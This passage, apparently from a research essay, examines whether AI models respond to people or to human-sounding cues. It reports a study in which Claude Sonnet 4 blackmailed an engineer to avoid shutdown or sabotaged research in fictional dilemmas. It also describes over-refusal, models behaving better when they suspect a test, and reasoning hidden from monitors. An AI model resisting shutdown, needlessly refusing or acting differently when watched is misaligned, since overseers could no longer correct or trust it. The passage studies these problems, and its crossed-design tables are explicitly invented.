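Dual-use prompts ask for knowledge that could be used for good or harm. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0, and a perfect score is 1. The same subtraction applied to the research model's XSTest results gives 0.76 − 0.092, or about 0.67, but the two sets of prompts are too different to compare their scores. The formula also assumes that refusing a dual-use prompt is correct, and a biologist with a good reason for asking might disagree.

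These errors resemble an animal's response to a crude trigger, but a refusal may not express concern for anyone. The model may refuse simply because training penalised certain kinds of answer. Developers also choose the penalties, and if they penalise one dangerous answer more heavily than many needless refusals, the model will learn a low threshold for refusing, much as selection should favour a low threshold for noticing infants. The words that trigger needless refusals suggest danger, not humanness, so even a perfect score on XSTest would not show that a model can tell a person from a convincing imitation.

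### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

If a model's good behaviour depends on surface features of its training examples, that behaviour should weaken when those features change. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three dilemmas. The researchers then gave copies of it different kinds of extra training, and measured the amount in tokens (words or pieces of words).

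| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning about values | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% or less |

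Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. The model had apparently learned how to act in scenes of that kind. The training text in which the AI gave advice was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. This training reduced misbehaviour on the test as much with a small fraction of the text, and it also improved the audit results.

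The content of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly fewer than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model learns more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of right actions. This gives some reason to hope that an AI's concern could follow a concept instead of a cue.

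The same paper gives an example of a surface cue affecting a model's behavior. In a version of the dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", even though the name made no difference to who would be harmed. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name the model stops acting as the character its developers trained and acts like the AIs of science fiction, many of which behave badly.

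Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents discussing how an AI should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models given the same examples could also adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. So a developer who looked only at the final stage of training could not tell which values a model had learned.

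Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, is less hopeful about current methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' assessment, since their direct training on dilemmas failed in the same way. They did most of their experiments on older and smaller models, and they warn that their tests cover only some of the situations in which a model might do harm.

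None of this work separates concern for people from concern for anything that sounds like a person. The engineer in the blackmail story has a name, a job and a secret affair, so a model could spare him either because it cared about people or because it responded to human details.

### Separating the cue from the person

Researchers could separate the two with a crossed design, which tests every combination of two or more factors. Suppose an AI agent has a job to finish but keeps getting messages that ask for help with something else, and stopping to help slows its own job. Some messages come from volunteers who lose a $5 payment if they get no help, and others come from a program that loses nothing. Half the messages from each source sound human, with a name, a greeting and some worry about the money. The rest are bare requests in the style of an error log. The agent can consult a record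 of who sent each message, and it has proof that the record is accurate.

The table gives invented results, as the percentage of messages that the agent stops to help with.

| Sender | Human-sounding message | Bare message |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 80 | 40 |
| A program | 75 | 35 |

Human-sounding cues raise the score by 40 points, whether the sender is a person (80 − 40) or a program (75 − 35). A human sender raises it by only 5 points, whether the message sounds human (80 − 75) or not (40 − 35). This agent's concern therefore depends almost entirely on the cue. It helps 75% of the programs that write like people, but only 40% of the people who write like machines.

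If the agent's concern were for people, the person effect would be larger than the cue effect. For example, the agent might help 80% of people who sound human and 75% of people who do not, but only 40% of programs that sound human and 35% of programs that do not. The person effect would then be 40 percentage points and the cue effect 5.

Averages can hide a mixed result. Suppose the agent helps 80% of people who sound human, 40% of people who do not, and 35% of programs however they sound. Sounding human does not help a program, and the agent's serious fault is that it neglects people who do not sound human. But the cue effect averages 20 points and the person effect 25, so the two look about equally important. Researchers therefore need to report all four scores.

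They also need many messages. With 100 in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point person effect would be about 9 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about 3 points. The messages should cover many situations, because a result from one story might depend on its oddities, as several studies of faces may have depended on a single pair of photographs.

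Tests of this size are practical. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) combines five fields of work, such as healthcare and cybersecurity, with four other factors to produce 900 situations for leading models. One of those factors, how the model can get safety evidence, would also be useful here. The model is offered a named safety report, has to search for a report that may exist, or has only scattered background records.

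The crossed test needs similar variety because "verified volunteer" in a record is also just a string of words, and an agent might respond to the word "volunteer" without understanding what a volunteer is. In some runs, the agent should therefore have to work out who is there, for example by noticing that one sender has answered 300 messages in a second. An agent concerned about people would have a reason to check, whereas one that responded to friendly language might never do so.

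### Mistakes, caution and exaggerated cues

An agent might help the human-sounding program because it wrongly believes the program is a person, much as a care home resident might believe a robot cat is hungry. Researchers could test for this by asking the agent after each run who it thinks sent the message. If it correctly answers that a program did and still helps 75% of the time, its behavior is closer to Lorenz's claim about people and dolls, that knowing what a doll is does not stop the response.

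Caution could produce the same score. An agent that is 90% sure it is dealing with a program might sensibly help anyway, in case it is wrong. The earlier argument about weighing the consequences of errors suggests a test. As helping takes more resources, a cautious agent should need to be surer that a person is there, so it should stop helping programs long before it stops helping people. An agent responding to the cue would cut back on helping both at about the same point.

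The test could also include exaggerated cues, in messages warmer and more personal than people usually write, to see whether the agent's concern keeps growing beyond the natural range. If the agent helped 80% of ordinary people but 95% of programs built to sound irresistible, that would be a small-scale version of the substitution that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If its concern levelled off, their comparison with artificial horses would be somewhat weaker.

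Researchers could also apply the crossed design to training. One copy of a model would learn only from examples in which everything that sounds human is a person. Another would learn from examples that include human-sounding programs and people who write like machines, with explanations of why only the people can lose anything. Researchers would then test both copies on new kinds of imitation. If the second copy did better only on imitations like those in its training, developers would have to anticipate every new cue. If it also did better on unfamiliar ones, that would suggest it had learned something about people. Kutasov and colleagues' results give some reason to hope for the second outcome.

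### When a model suspects a test

Most tests of harmful behaviour use invented victims because researchers cannot put real people in danger. A model that correctly infers that no version of the story involves real people might ignore the victims, and the researchers would then wrongly conclude that it does not care about real people. Using volunteers who could lose a little money avoids this problem, but the model could still infer that it is being watched and behave better than usual.

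The distortion can be large. Suppose an agent normally produces the first set of invented scores, with a cue effect of 40 and a person effect of 5. When it suspects a test, it does what it thinks the researchers want and helps 80% of people and 10% of programs, regardless of how they sound. If it suspects a test in half of all runs, its average scores look like this.

| Sender | Human-sounding message | Bare message |
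|---|---|---|
| A person | 80 | 60 |
| A program | 42.5 | 22.5 |

The cue effect falls to 20 points and the person effect rises to 37.5. The researchers would conclude that the agent mainly cares about people, even though it responds almost entirely to the cue whenever it thinks nobody is checking.

Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal which runs to discount. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model could therefore suspect a test without mentioning it. A model might also write that a situation looks artificial but act as it would have anyway, in which case discounting the run would be a mistake.

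One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic added measures to do this in January 2026 to the second version of Petri, its automated tool for testing models, because models had been recognising that they were in a test. Another remedy is to look inside the model for activity that accompanies suspicion of being tested, as Lindsey's team does when it monitors other kinds of hidden reasoning. Researchers could then compare runs where that activity is strong with runs where it is weak, or suppress it and see whether the scores change. But they have to identify the activity from examples, probably of tests that are fairly easy to recognise, so their detector might respond to obvious signs of a test and miss cases where a model had recognised subtler ones.
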